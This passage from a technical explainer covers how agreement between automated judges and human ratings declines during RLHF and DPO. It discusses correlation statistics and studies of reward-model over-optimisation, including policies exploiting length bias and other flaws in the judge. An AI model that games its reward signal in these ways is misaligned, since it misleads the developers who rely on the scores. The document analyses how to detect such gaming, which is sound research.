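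Within-prompt correlations are less precise for the same number of labels, because each prompt's average must be estimated from the same data. With two responses to each of 50 prompts, 100 labels give only about as much precision as 51 independent ones, and the interval for a within-prompt ρ of 0.61 widens to between 0.40 and 0.76. Detecting the fall from 0.84 to 0.61 then takes about 124 labels per checkpoint instead of 63. Collecting more responses per prompt reduces this loss, but the same budget then covers fewer prompts.

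Fisher's formula also assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed, and ratings from 1 to 5 are not. The bootstrap is a safer method. It recomputes the statistic on many random resamples of the data. Landesberg resampled whole prompts rather than single responses because responses to the same prompt aren't independent.

Checking the correlation more often makes a false alarm more likely. Even if nothing had changed, ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. A developer who plans ten checks can use a stricter threshold or confirm any alarm with a new batch of labels.

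### Four ways to get from 0.84 to 0.61

A real fall in ρ still needs an explanation. The table starts from a judge with a correlation of 0.84 and scores with standard deviations (SD) of 1, then shows separate changes that each lower ρ to 0.61. The relation between J and H is linear in every row.

| Change | SD of J | SD of H | Covariance | Slope of H on J | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
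| Judge scores are half as spread out | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Human ratings are noisier | 1.00 | 1.38 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| The judge also rewards a feature that people ignore | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Each judge point brings half the human gain | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

ρ can't distinguish these cases, but the slope can. It stays at 0.84 when the judge's scores bunch together or the ratings get noisier, because a one-point lead with the judge still predicts the same lead with people. It falls by about half when the judge starts to reward a feature that people ignore, or when the features it rewards matter less to them.

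Covariance is a poor guide to why the correlation fell. It drops most in the harmless case of a narrower spread, and doesn't change when the judge rewards an irrelevant feature. It is still worth recording with the slope because it shows how much slightly more optimisation could raise human scores.

Statisticians call the narrower spread *range restriction*. It is likely in RLHF, because training removes the responses that the judge scores poorly, and the judge and humans agree most easily about bad responses. Landesberg found that widening the range by adding a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt raised the pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, while the judge remained just as weak at choosing between the other responses. In the translation competitions that *Tangled up in BLEU* discusses, the leading metrics correlated with human ratings at up to 0.9 across all systems, but markedly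 less across the best few.

If the relation between J and H is linear and the scatter around it is constant, one can work out how far ρ should fall from range restriction alone. With u as the new standard deviation of J divided by the old one,

new ρ = uρ / √(1 − ρ² + u²ρ²)

If the spread is halved, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.61, as in the table. If the spread had shrunk by only a fifth, the formula would predict 0.78, and the smaller spread alone would not explain an observed 0.61. For within-prompt correlations, the formula uses the spread within prompts.

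The slope's sampling error grows as the spread shrinks. With 100 independent labels, the 95% margin is about ±0.11 at baseline and ±0.21 after the spread has halved. That many labels are enough to distinguish a slope of 0.84 from one of 0.42, but not to detect a small decline.

### Noisier human ratings

Two people often rate the same response differently, and so does one person on two different days. The *reliability* of a set of scores is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between responses and not rating error. If the errors are random and independent, the correlation that a developer observes is

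observed ρ = true ρ × √(reliability of J × reliability of H)

A frozen judge that always gives the same response the same score has a reliability of 1, so noise in the human ratings usually lowers the correlation more. Averaging several ratings raises reliability. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.42, the average of six has a reliability of 0.81. A judge with a true correlation of 0.93 would then have a measured correlation of 0.84 with the average of six raters and 0.60 with one rater. If a developer used six raters for the baseline and, to save money, one for each later checkpoint, that change could cause almost all of the fall in correlation.

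In published data, too, the correlation depends on how the ratings are combined. Elangovan and colleagues compared Mistral Large's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from three experts per summary. For relevance, the Spearman correlation was 0.42 with a single expert and 0.54 with the median of the three. It was 0.61 when they used means instead of medians for both the experts and the model.

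Disagreement among raters can also flatter a judge. In a dataset where people decide whether one sentence follows from another, Elangovan and colleagues found an alpha of 0.70 among the human annotators and 0.72 between the human majority and Claude 3 Sonnet, as if the model were as good as a person. The picture changed once they separated the items by how far the annotators had agreed:

| Items | Alpha among people | Alpha, model against human majority |
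|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five annotators agreed (58%) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Fewer than four of five agreed (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Human agreement is 1.00 by construction because these are the items on which everyone agreed, so the gap of 0.17 overstates the model's disadvantage. But the model's 0.83 still shows that it made mistakes where people had no doubts. In a simulation, even a scorer that chose labels at random seemed to match or beat human agreement when enough labels were uncertain.

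Monitoring should therefore keep the mix of clear and disputed cases constant or show it in the results. As a policy improves, its responses to a prompt may become so similar in quality that people can hardly choose between them. Agreement among people then drops, and judge-human agreement drops with it. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of human agreement. A drop in judge-human agreement is much more worrying on responses where people are unanimous than on those where they are split.

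Rating errors that average out to zero don't bias the slope, but raters who sometimes click at random lower it. If a fifth of the ratings have nothing to do with the response, both the covariance and the slope fall by a fifth. This drop can be mistaken for gaming unless one checks how well the raters agree with one another and how they rated the old responses.

### Ageing judges and small tuning sets

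A judge can also become less accurate on responses from a model that never trained against it. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on pairs of responses to mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect, from older and weaker models such as Gemma 2 9B. They then tested the judges on pairs from newer and stronger models such as Llama 3.3 70B. Accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points in all nine combinations of base model and training method. They measured accuracy against the known answer to each problem rather than human preference.

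Unfamiliarity with the newer responses seems to explain much of the loss. Eight of the nine judges trained on those responses did worse on the older ones, which would be surprising if the stronger models' mistakes were simply harder to catch. The same could happen in RLHF as the policy's responses drift away from those in the judge's training data. To separate ageing from gaming, a developer can collect ratings for a few responses from another model that is about as capable as the current policy but has never been optimised against the judge. A similar fall in ρ on those responses would point to ageing.

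Singh and colleagues also found that their judges were less accurate on new questions than on questions they had seen in training, even when the responses were new in both cases. Accuracy was lower in nearly every comparison, by up to 10.2 points. A baseline measured on prompts from the judge's training data would therefore be too high, and the first checkpoint measured on other prompts would seem to show a decline.

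Tuning an LLM judge's instructions on a small set of examples can inflate the baseline in the same way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports that a judge of code quality matched the reference score exactly in 80% of cases on the 15 code directories used for tuning, but in only 51.9% on the full set of 54. Expert engineers scored only the 15 tuning directories. A model that Wahi had tuned to imitate the engineers scored the other 39, so the source of the reference scores changed along with the test set.

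The sample is also small. The judge matched the labels on 12 of 15 directories (80%), which is compatible with a true rate of about 55% to 93%. If it got the same 12 right in the full run, it matched 16 of the 39 model-made labels, or 41%. Overfitting to the tuning set is a plausible reason for the gap, but errors in the model-made labels could account for some of it. This single-author field report is a reason to measure the baseline on examples not used in tuning, but it can't be used to estimate how much agreement usually shrinks.

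### What a fall costs

Even an innocent fall in ρ makes the judge less useful for estimating what people think. Suppose a developer wants to know the average human score of a checkpoint's responses. People rate a random sample of n responses, and the judge scores a much larger number. If the judge's average on the rated sample is below its average on the large set, the sample was probably a little worse than usual, and the developer can correct for it:

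estimated mean H = mean H in the sample + slope × (mean J overall − mean J in the sample)

The correction removes the part of the sampling error that J can predict, which is a share ρ² of the variance. With unlimited judge scores, each human label is therefore as informative as 1/(1 − ρ²) labels without the judge. For example, 100 human labels are as informative as 340 when ρ is 0.84 and 160 when ρ is 0.61. With only 1,000 judge scores, the 340 drops to 270.

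Pooled correlation is the relevant measure when a judge is used to estimate a policy's average quality over all prompts, because recognising hard prompts helps with that estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) ranks translation metrics by how much human annotation they save. On English-German translations, that ranking closely followed pooled correlation, and the metric with the highest correlation within each item came fifth. A judge that is valuable for measuring a policy can therefore be much less useful for training it.

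The number of human labels needed after a fall in ρ depends on why it fell. If the judge's scores have only become less spread out, the scatter around the line is unchanged, and n labels estimate the human average as precisely as they did at baseline. The judge contributes less only because there is less variation to explain. If the judge has begun to reward something that people ignore, the same precision requires 2.1 times as many labels.

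The correction can be trusted even when the policy games the judge, as long as the human labels come from a random sample of the current checkpoint's responses. It fails if the developer saves money by keeping the slope and the human ratings from an earlier checkpoint and updating only the judge's average, because any points the policy gained by gaming the judge then count as human approval.

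## What happens to agreement with people during RLHF?

A reward model's scores can agree with human judgments through a moderate amount of RLHF and then stop agreeing if training continues. Researchers at OpenAI reported this in 2020, using human labellers' judgments as the standard. Several later studies replaced the labellers with a second model, which gives smoother curves but less evidence about human judgments.

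### Human preferences and the reward model's predictions, 2020

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used RLHF with PPO to train GPT-3-style models to summarise Reddit posts. To see how far they could optimise against the reward model, they trained several policies against an early version of it, each with a different KL penalty coefficient β. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those the original posters had written.

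Light optimisation improved the summaries, according to the labellers. With stronger optimisation, actual preferences fell short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually the reward model became "anti-correlated with human preferences". The phrase describes two curves, predicted and actual preference, that move in opposite directions as optimisation increases, not a correlation coefficient (ρ) computed across individual summaries.

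The policies differed in β, so if PPO came close to the ideal solutions, they approximate the policies π_t at increasing values of t. The covariance identity then implies that where human preference fell, judge and human scores for summaries of the same post had become negatively correlated on average.

When labellers compared pairs of summaries from the study's final policies, the reward models still picked the preferred summary 62% of the time. ROUGE, an older metric that counts word overlap with a reference summary, agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs from the supervised models, which had not gone through RLHF. On pairs from the RLHF policy, it agreed with them only about 50% of the time, no better than chance. PPO had never optimised for ROUGE, so gaming can't explain that drop. More likely, the better summaries differed in ways that word overlap doesn't capture.

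One flaw that PPO could exploit was the reward model's bias towards longer summaries. Labellers made small edits to improve summaries, and other people and the reward model then chose between the original and edited versions. When the edit made a summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. The policies learned to write longer summaries. However, controlling for length lowered people's preference for them over the reference summaries by only about five percentage points, so most of the improvement was not due to length.

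### A held-out reward model, 2022

Collecting human comparisons at every checkpoint is slow and expensive. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic therefore tried a cheaper test in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They used one reward model as the judge for training the policy and the other only to score the policy's answers during training. They tested policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

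The two judges gave similar average scores up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the training judge's average rose above the other judge's. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones, and policies trained against small ones eventually received low scores from the 52-billion-parameter judge.

The experiment checks the policy against a second model that has much in common with the training judge. Both learned from the same crowdworkers' choices, so both may overrate, say, confident or long answers. If a policy exploits a shared flaw, both scores rise and the test doesn't detect it. Bai and colleagues call the experiment inconclusive for this reason. It can reveal that a policy is exploiting the quirks of one half of the data, but agreement between the two judges doesn't show that people would agree too.

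The researchers also had crowdworkers compare snapshots of their later policies. The policies improved considerably during training, but their Elo scores (chess-style ratings based on people's choices between models) didn't match the reward model's predictions. The researchers attributed a significant part of the mismatch to the policy's answers shifting away from those in the reward model's training data.

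At an earlier stage of the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, for example recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. On prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, reward-model scores had risen into the upper tail of the comparison data, where the reward model had few training examples. On ordinary requests for help, scores were still well within the usual range. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness in the same run. A correlation pooled over both kinds of prompt could easily have hidden this.

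### Lower accuracy on newer policies' answers

Bai and colleagues also tested a reward model on human comparisons from three successive sources. Its accuracy was 74% on answers mostly from their initial models, 70% on answers that an earlier reward model had selected from several candidates, and 67% on answers from RLHF policies. The researchers attribute the decline to good answers being harder to tell apart. Over-optimisation would cause a similar decline, but this reward model had trained on comparisons from all three sources, so the newer answers weren't unfamiliar to it.

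Figures from Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) support that explanation. Meta's annotators recorded how strongly they preferred one answer to the other, and the helpfulness reward model's accuracy depended heavily on the strength of that preference:

| Human preference | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% |

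Suppose people initially rate one response "significantly better" in half of the test pairs and "better" in the other half. The judge's accuracy is then 74%. If the policy improves and the ratings become half "better" and half "slightly better", accuracy drops to 64%, even though the judge's accuracy at each level hasn't changed. A developer can check for this by comparing accuracy within each level of human preference.

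The Meta researchers also expected a real decline. They wrote that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on a newer policy's answers unless it learns from them, so they collected fresh comparisons before each new round of training. They supported the claim with a citation to earlier work, not a measurement of their own.

Three annotators rated answers on a seven-point scale, and the reward models' scores were well calibrated against those ratings. The researchers also compared their reward models with a more general one, trained on open datasets, to check whether the scores were drifting away from human preferences. They saw no drift, and suggested that regular updates to the models might be preventing it.

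Even so, the size of Llama 2's lead over ChatGPT depended on the judge. Meta's reward models gave Llama 2 the largest lead. GPT-4 gave the latest version of Llama 2 a win rate of just over 60%. In the human evaluation of helpfulness, the largest Llama 2 model won 36% of comparisons and tied 31.5%, which makes 52% if a tie counts as half a win. The tests used different prompts, so the judges may not explain the whole gap.

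### An experiment with a gold judge

In 2022, Gao and colleagues traced the whole rise and fall with their 6-billion-parameter gold judge. They had it score pairs of answers from the starting policy and always marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They kept 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. These reward models then served as training judges.

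In most runs the policy had 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers either optimised it with PPO, usually without an explicit KL penalty, or left it unchanged and used best-of-n. At each stage they recorded the average score from each of the two judges. To make the two averages comparable, they set the starting policy's average to zero for every judge and rescaled the training judges' scores.

One prompt from the best-of-n runs was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, a small training judge scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold judge gave it 0.48. Among 100 answers, the training judge's top choice was about a tornado and its flying debris, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold judge scored at −0.34. Among 30,000, its top choice was a pothole, at 0.95. The gold judge gave the pothole 0.55, more than it had given the sponge, so its scores did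 not always match what a person would accept.

Gao and colleagues say that their method does not capture any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. In the later conference version, they add that the method can give only a lower bound on over-optimisation, and that the underestimate probably grows as the training judge approaches the gold judge in size.

### Where the gold score peaks

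Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose and then fell in a regular pattern, which Gao and colleagues describe in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The square root is convenient because the training judge's score rises roughly linearly with d. Bai and colleagues, who had noticed this linear relationship earlier, explain that a small change in the policy raises the score in proportion to the size of the change, but raises KL in proportion to the square of that size.

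The table gives the two fitted curves, where a and b are coefficients and ln is the natural logarithm. The other rows follow from the first by algebra. The peak is where the slope is zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | d(a − b·d) | d(a − b·ln d) |
| Slope | a − 2b·d | a − b − b·ln d |
| d at the peak | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | a²/(4b) | b·e^(a/b − 1) |
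| d where the gain is gone | a/b | e^(a/b) |

(A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

The best-of-n curve has the same shape as the earlier worked example with a peak, where the human score's gain is d(a − b·d) with a = 1.41 and b = 0.5. These round numbers are illustrative, not estimates from Gao and colleagues, who plot their fitted coefficients against reward-model size. The gain peaks at a KL of 2, as before. Best-of-n has a KL of ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak is at about n = 19. By n = 8,100 the gain has fallen to zero, and picking the answer the judge scores highest is no better than picking one at random.

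For reinforcement learning, take a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, again for illustration:

| d | KL | Gain in gold score | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.67 | −0.12 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 | −0.20 |

The slope nearly halves between a KL of 1 and a KL of 4, long before the peak at a KL of 20. If the training judge's score rises steadily with d, this slope is proportional to the gain in gold score per extra judge point. Under an ideal optimiser, that ratio equals the regression slope of H on J. A developer who tracked it would therefore see much of the decline early in training. The formula can't describe the very beginning, though, because its slope is infinite at d = 0, and Gao and colleagues say it probably doesn't hold there.

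In the reinforcement learning runs, the same a fitted well for every size of reward model, while b shrank as the reward model grew. Small changes in b have large effects. In the example, lowering b from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from a KL of 20 to 106 and raises the maximum gain from 0.90 to 1.55.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they checked them up to n = 60,000. Rafailov and colleagues later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fit DPO when they used GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score. In the original study, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. More data helped after that, but, as Aouad and colleagues point out, the study gives no explicit law for the effect of data.

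Two other results are less intuitive. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. A KL penalty also didn't improve the gold score at any given KL. It only made the policy stop moving away from its starting point sooner, much like ending training early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

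KL is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, yet reached a higher peak gold score. A KL limit that is safe for one method therefore may not be safe for the other.

### A widening gap and a falling correlation

Bai and colleagues watched for a gap between two average scores, and Gao and colleagues also use such a gap to describe how far a policy has exploited its judge. A widening gap means that the judge's scores increasingly overstate progress, but it doesn't show whether progress has stopped.

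Two judges from the earlier examples show the difference. A developer can optimise against the first, the noisy judge, indefinitely. With the second, human scores peak at t = 2. The gap is the rise in the judge's average score minus the rise in the average human score.

| t | Gap, noisy judge | ρ, noisy judge | Gap, second judge | ρ, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.85 |
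| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.71 | 2.25 | −0.63 |

At t = 3, the noisy judge still has the larger gap, but only training with the second judge is doing harm. A developer who stopped training when the gap reached 1 would stop too early with the noisy judge and, by luck, at exactly the right time with the second.

Gao and colleagues similarly attribute the difference between a and the slope of the training judge's own score to noise. They attribute b mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the relation between the two judges weakens. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. This interpretation fits the curves, but the curves are averages, and many different relations between individual scores could produce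 them.

Measuring the gap also requires both scores to be on a common scale. Gao and colleagues could adjust their training judges to the gold judge's scale, but a reward model's score has no natural conversion into a human rating from 1 to 5. Correlation avoids that problem but requires both scores for the same answers.

### Accuracy under the current policy

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured agreement directly in a small artificial task. Each answer was a point on a plane, the true reward was a known function with many peaks and valleys, and the reward model was a tiny neural network. At each stage of training, the researchers drew pairs of points from the current policy and checked how often the reward model ranked them in the same order as the true reward. Accuracy started high and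 fell quickly as the policy moved. The true reward first rose, then declined.

In their explanation, a reward model that is too simple to match human preferences everywhere becomes most accurate on the kind of answers in its training data. Even with unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's answers, it would be the best fit for that policy, not for the one that RLHF produces later. They propose reusing the old comparisons but giving more weight to those whose answers the current policy is more likely to write. In the artificial task, this made the reward model more accurate on answers like the current policy's and let training continue to a better result.

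For language models, the evidence is less direct. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. Their method achieved a win rate of 73.6% against the reference summaries, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge instead, the win rates were 70.4% and 57.0%. No people rated the summaries in either test.

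The method also changes the KL penalty, so a more accurate reward model may not explain all of these gains. After each round, the penalty measures drift from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate single-run comparison, making only that change and keeping the old reward model raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. The reweighting was also very mild, because the researchers raised each weight to the power of 0.001 to keep the estimates stable. A comparison that should have counted a million times as much as another counted only 1.4% more. The improvement is therefore weak evidence of how much accuracy the original reward model had lost.

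## Does DPO show the same decline?

DPO can over-optimise too. As a policy moves away from its starting point, its win rate typically rises and then falls, much as in RLHF. In the published curves, the judges are models, mostly versions of GPT-4, rather than people. The cause is partly different from that in RLHF, because offline DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons and has no separate reward model to exploit.

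### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Because DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers in each pair, it puts no direct limit on any other answer. Suppose the sky prompt has just three possible answers: A, the good explanation, B, the vague one, and C, which wrongly claims that the sky reflects the sea. An annotator has compared A with B and picked A, and nobody has looked at C. If people did rate all three, they would give them 5, 3 and 1. With β at 0.1, two very different policies reach the same loss:

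| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL | Mean H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.69 | 0 | 3.4 |
| First | 64% | 16% | 20% | 0.63 | 0.15 | 3.9 |
| Second | 4% | 1% | 95% | 0.63 | 1.35 | 1.2 |

Both trained policies make A four times as likely as B, and the DPO loss depends only on that ratio. In RLHF, the second policy would keep generating C, the reward model would score it each time, and the KL penalty would be about nine times as large as for the first policy.

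Rafailov and colleagues give a starker example in their 2024 study of over-optimisation in DPO. One annotator prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and C is again missing from the data. A policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B minimises the loss, but so does one that always gives C.

A loss can permit such a policy without producing it, so the researchers also trained a small network on a toy problem. The network chose one of three actions at each of three steps. It learned first from three example sequences and then from a single comparison between two sequences. DPO and two related methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while the two compared sequences tended to become less likely. The DPO results were noisy and varied between runs, as one would expect if many solutions fit the data equally well.

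A falling probability for the chosen answers isn't a sign of trouble by itself. The reference policy has usually been trained on those answers, so almost any move away from that policy makes them less likely on average. In the summarisation experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, win rates at first improved as the probability fell, and dropped only after it had fallen further.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why β restrains DPO less than one might expect. Let δ be the gap between the two answers' log-ratios, log(π/π₀). Near the reference policy, the loss for a pair is approximately

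0.69 − βδ/2 + β²δ²/8

The middle term pushes the gap wider, and the last term pushes against this. If the pairs are fresh samples from the current policy, the last term pushes the policy in the same direction as a KL penalty. If the pairs are old, it restrains the policy only on the answers in those pairs. Both trained policies in the table have a δ of 1.39, so the term is the same for both, even though one has moved much further. In a four-answer test problem, Nguyen and colleagues found that the term's push closely matched that of a real KL penalty when β was large. As β shrank, the match quickly got worse, and the two could even push in opposite directions.

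Poor coverage of the possible answers may not fully explain the decline. Nguyen and colleagues cite experiments by Tang and colleagues in which offline methods declined more than online ones, and differences in data coverage and quality did not convincingly explain the gap. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists other proposed causes, including pairs whose two answers are too similar. Its own explanation is that the implicit reward does not account for unseen answers. These explanations overlap, and none requires a flawed reward model.

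### Win rates rise, then fall

Rafailov and colleagues tested how common the decline is on the Reddit summarisation task. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries, using three objectives and seven values of β, for a total of 63 combinations. The objectives were DPO; IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss that targets a fixed gap between the two summaries; and SLiC, whose loss gives no incentive to widen the gap once it is large enough.

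Each run made a single pass through the data, with four intermediate checkpoints. At each checkpoint, GPT-4 Turbo compared the model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the human-written ones, with each pair in random order to cancel any preference for the summary shown first.

For all three objectives, win rates first rose and then fell as KL increased. In runs where a small β let the policy move far, the best checkpoint typically came after only 25% of the epoch, and the win rate then dropped while KL kept growing. The policy had not yet seen any example twice, so memorising repeated examples can't explain this early decline.

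Larger models were more robust to over-optimisation. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and started to over-optimise almost at once. IPO drifted less than DPO at the same β, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline. The researchers saw similar curves when they trained Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with DPO and SLiC.

They also tried a version of DPO that penalises length. This changed how win rate varied with KL, but the decline remained and may have got worse, so longer summaries alone do not explain it.

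The shape of the curves is not very precise. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of about six percentage points, so the pattern over many runs is more convincing than any single peak. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fits the curves well, but this is therefore only weak evidence that DPO over-optimises in the same way, especially as a quadratic in d, which they used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well.

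GPT-4 Turbo did not label the training pairs, so it is a more independent check than the training loss. But its judgments reflect its own preferences, and people might have placed the peak earlier or later.

### Accuracy on old pairs is a poor guide

A developer who trains with DPO can track *implicit-reward accuracy*, the share of held-out pairs in which the implicit reward is higher for the preferred answer, with little extra computation. Rafailov and colleagues compared this accuracy with win rates across their checkpoints. They found little or no relationship for DPO and SLiC. For IPO they found a weak positive relationship, but it disappeared within each model size because it came entirely from larger models doing better on both measures. Training loss was no better a predictor of win rates.

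*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) studied a different measure, *ranking accuracy*. This is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred answer a higher probability, without dividing by the reference policy's probability. Suppose the reference policy makes B eight times as likely as the preferred answer, A, and training doubles A's probability and halves B's. The implicit reward now favours A, but B is still twice as likely, so the ranking is wrong.

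DPO corrects such rankings slowly. Chen and colleagues prove that the ranking becomes correct only once the loss on that pair has fallen to −log σ(βc), where c is the logarithm of π₀(B)/π₀(A). If two 300-word answers differ in log-probability by 0.1 per word, c is 30. With β at 0.1, the loss then has to fall from 0.69 to 0.05.

A 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of its initially wrong rankings by the point of lowest validation loss. Most of the finished models tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat, ranked fewer than 60% of answer pairs correctly on common preference datasets. Length is part of the reason, because a longer answer usually has a lower total probability and people often prefer the longer one.

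Chen and colleagues then compared ranking accuracy with win rate during training, with GPT-4 judging 500 answers to prompts from the training data. Early on, both rose together. Once the model's weights had moved far enough from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was also still improving, whereas in ordinary overfitting it would get worse. They describe the two measures as "anti-correlated" in this phase. As in the OpenAI summarisation study, the term refers to how two averages moved during training, not to ρ across individual answers.

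In a second experiment, they varied the weight of the reference policy in the loss from zero to twice its normal value. Ranking accuracy and win rate continued to move together at larger weights. They suspect that widening the gap between old answers eventually damages writing abilities that the model acquired before DPO.

The two studies are reasonably consistent. Neither kind of accuracy uses answers written by the current policy. In the three-answer example, both trained policies score 100% on both measures because each ranks A above B, yet one gives the wrong answer 95% of the time.

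The same problem appears with length in real models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), citing earlier work by Park and colleagues, reports that DPO's implicit reward correlates only weakly with length on preference data like that used in training. The correlation is substantial on answers sampled from the trained policy, so a check on stored pairs would have missed most of it.

### When a judge labels new answers

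In each round of *iterated* DPO, the current policy writes new answers, a judge picks the better and worse ones, and the policy trains on those pairs. *Online* DPO does the same with every batch. Either way, if the policy starts to give answer C, C soon appears in a pair and the judge can reject it. But the developer now depends on the judge to assess answers that the policy has learned to write, as in RLHF.

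Selection makes the judge's mistakes more common in the training data. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) analyses iterated DPO for mathematics, where an imperfect checker picks the best of N attempts. Suppose 2% of the attempts at a hard problem are wrong but pass the check. The chance that at least one of these appears is 8% with four attempts and 73% with 64. If one does, DPO may train on it as the preferred answer.

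Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, report results round by round. They trained Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds, each time using the previous round's policy as the new reference. A 13-billion-parameter reward model, UltraRM, labelled the new pairs, and the researchers then reversed some of the labels at random. GPT-4.1 nano compared the answers with those of the model before DPO, which gave these win rates:

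| Labels reversed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |

With 1,000 test prompts, the drop from 61.5% to 59.7% could be due to chance. On prompts from a different dataset, the win rate with 10% of labels reversed fell from 57.4% to 51.1%, which is less likely to be due to chance.

This looks like over-optimisation but probably isn't gaming. UltraRM's average score for the policy also fell in the third round, from 0.621 to 0.589, whereas a policy gaming UltraRM would have kept raising it. Fu and Xue blame label errors that accumulate as each round's policy becomes the next reference. The policy improved steadily without reversed labels, which supports their explanation. Three rounds may also have been too few for UltraRM's own biases to do visible harm.

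Unlike random errors, a judge's biases push in the same direction every round. The best-known is a bias toward long answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on pairs labelled by GPT-4o wrote answers about 200 characters longer than a model trained on pairs that always favoured the larger model's answer. The paper gives GPT-4o's preference for long answers as the likely cause. That experiment used offline DPO. In iterated DPO, the next round starts from the longer answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports that always choosing the highest-scoring answer makes answers longer with each round, so its method chooses the shortest answer among those with nearly the top score.

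A weak judge can do more damage. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues ran online DPO on models of up to 7 billion parameters with several labelling judges. When the judge was DeBERTa, a small and fairly old language model, policies trained for harmlessness often won over 90% of comparisons with their starting model, as scored by DeBERTa itself. Some of these policies lost more than ten points of average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

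Stronger judges generally gave smaller gains and less damage. Gemma 2B lost 9.6 points on average with Beaver, a judge built for safety, and the loss varied greatly between repeat runs. Oh and colleagues measured benchmark accuracy and did not ask people to rate the answers, so their results don't directly show human preference. Still, a model that has lost that much ability is unlikely to please many users.

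Other studies have found no such decline. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes iterated DPO on improved answers and reports no consistent sign of reward hacking, because scores on mathematics, knowledge and truthfulness tests stayed roughly stable. Those tests would not reveal a policy that had only become wordier or used more lists. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested whether traits such as misanthropy grow over repeated DPO cycles and found that they did not when each cycle restarted from the initial model. No judge chose the pairs in that experiment, so it is evidence about how traits accumulate but not about gaming.

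There is little evidence, partly because researchers have had other priorities. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) notes that research on collecting new preferences for DPO has mostly focused on reducing the amount of data needed.

### Which correlation to track

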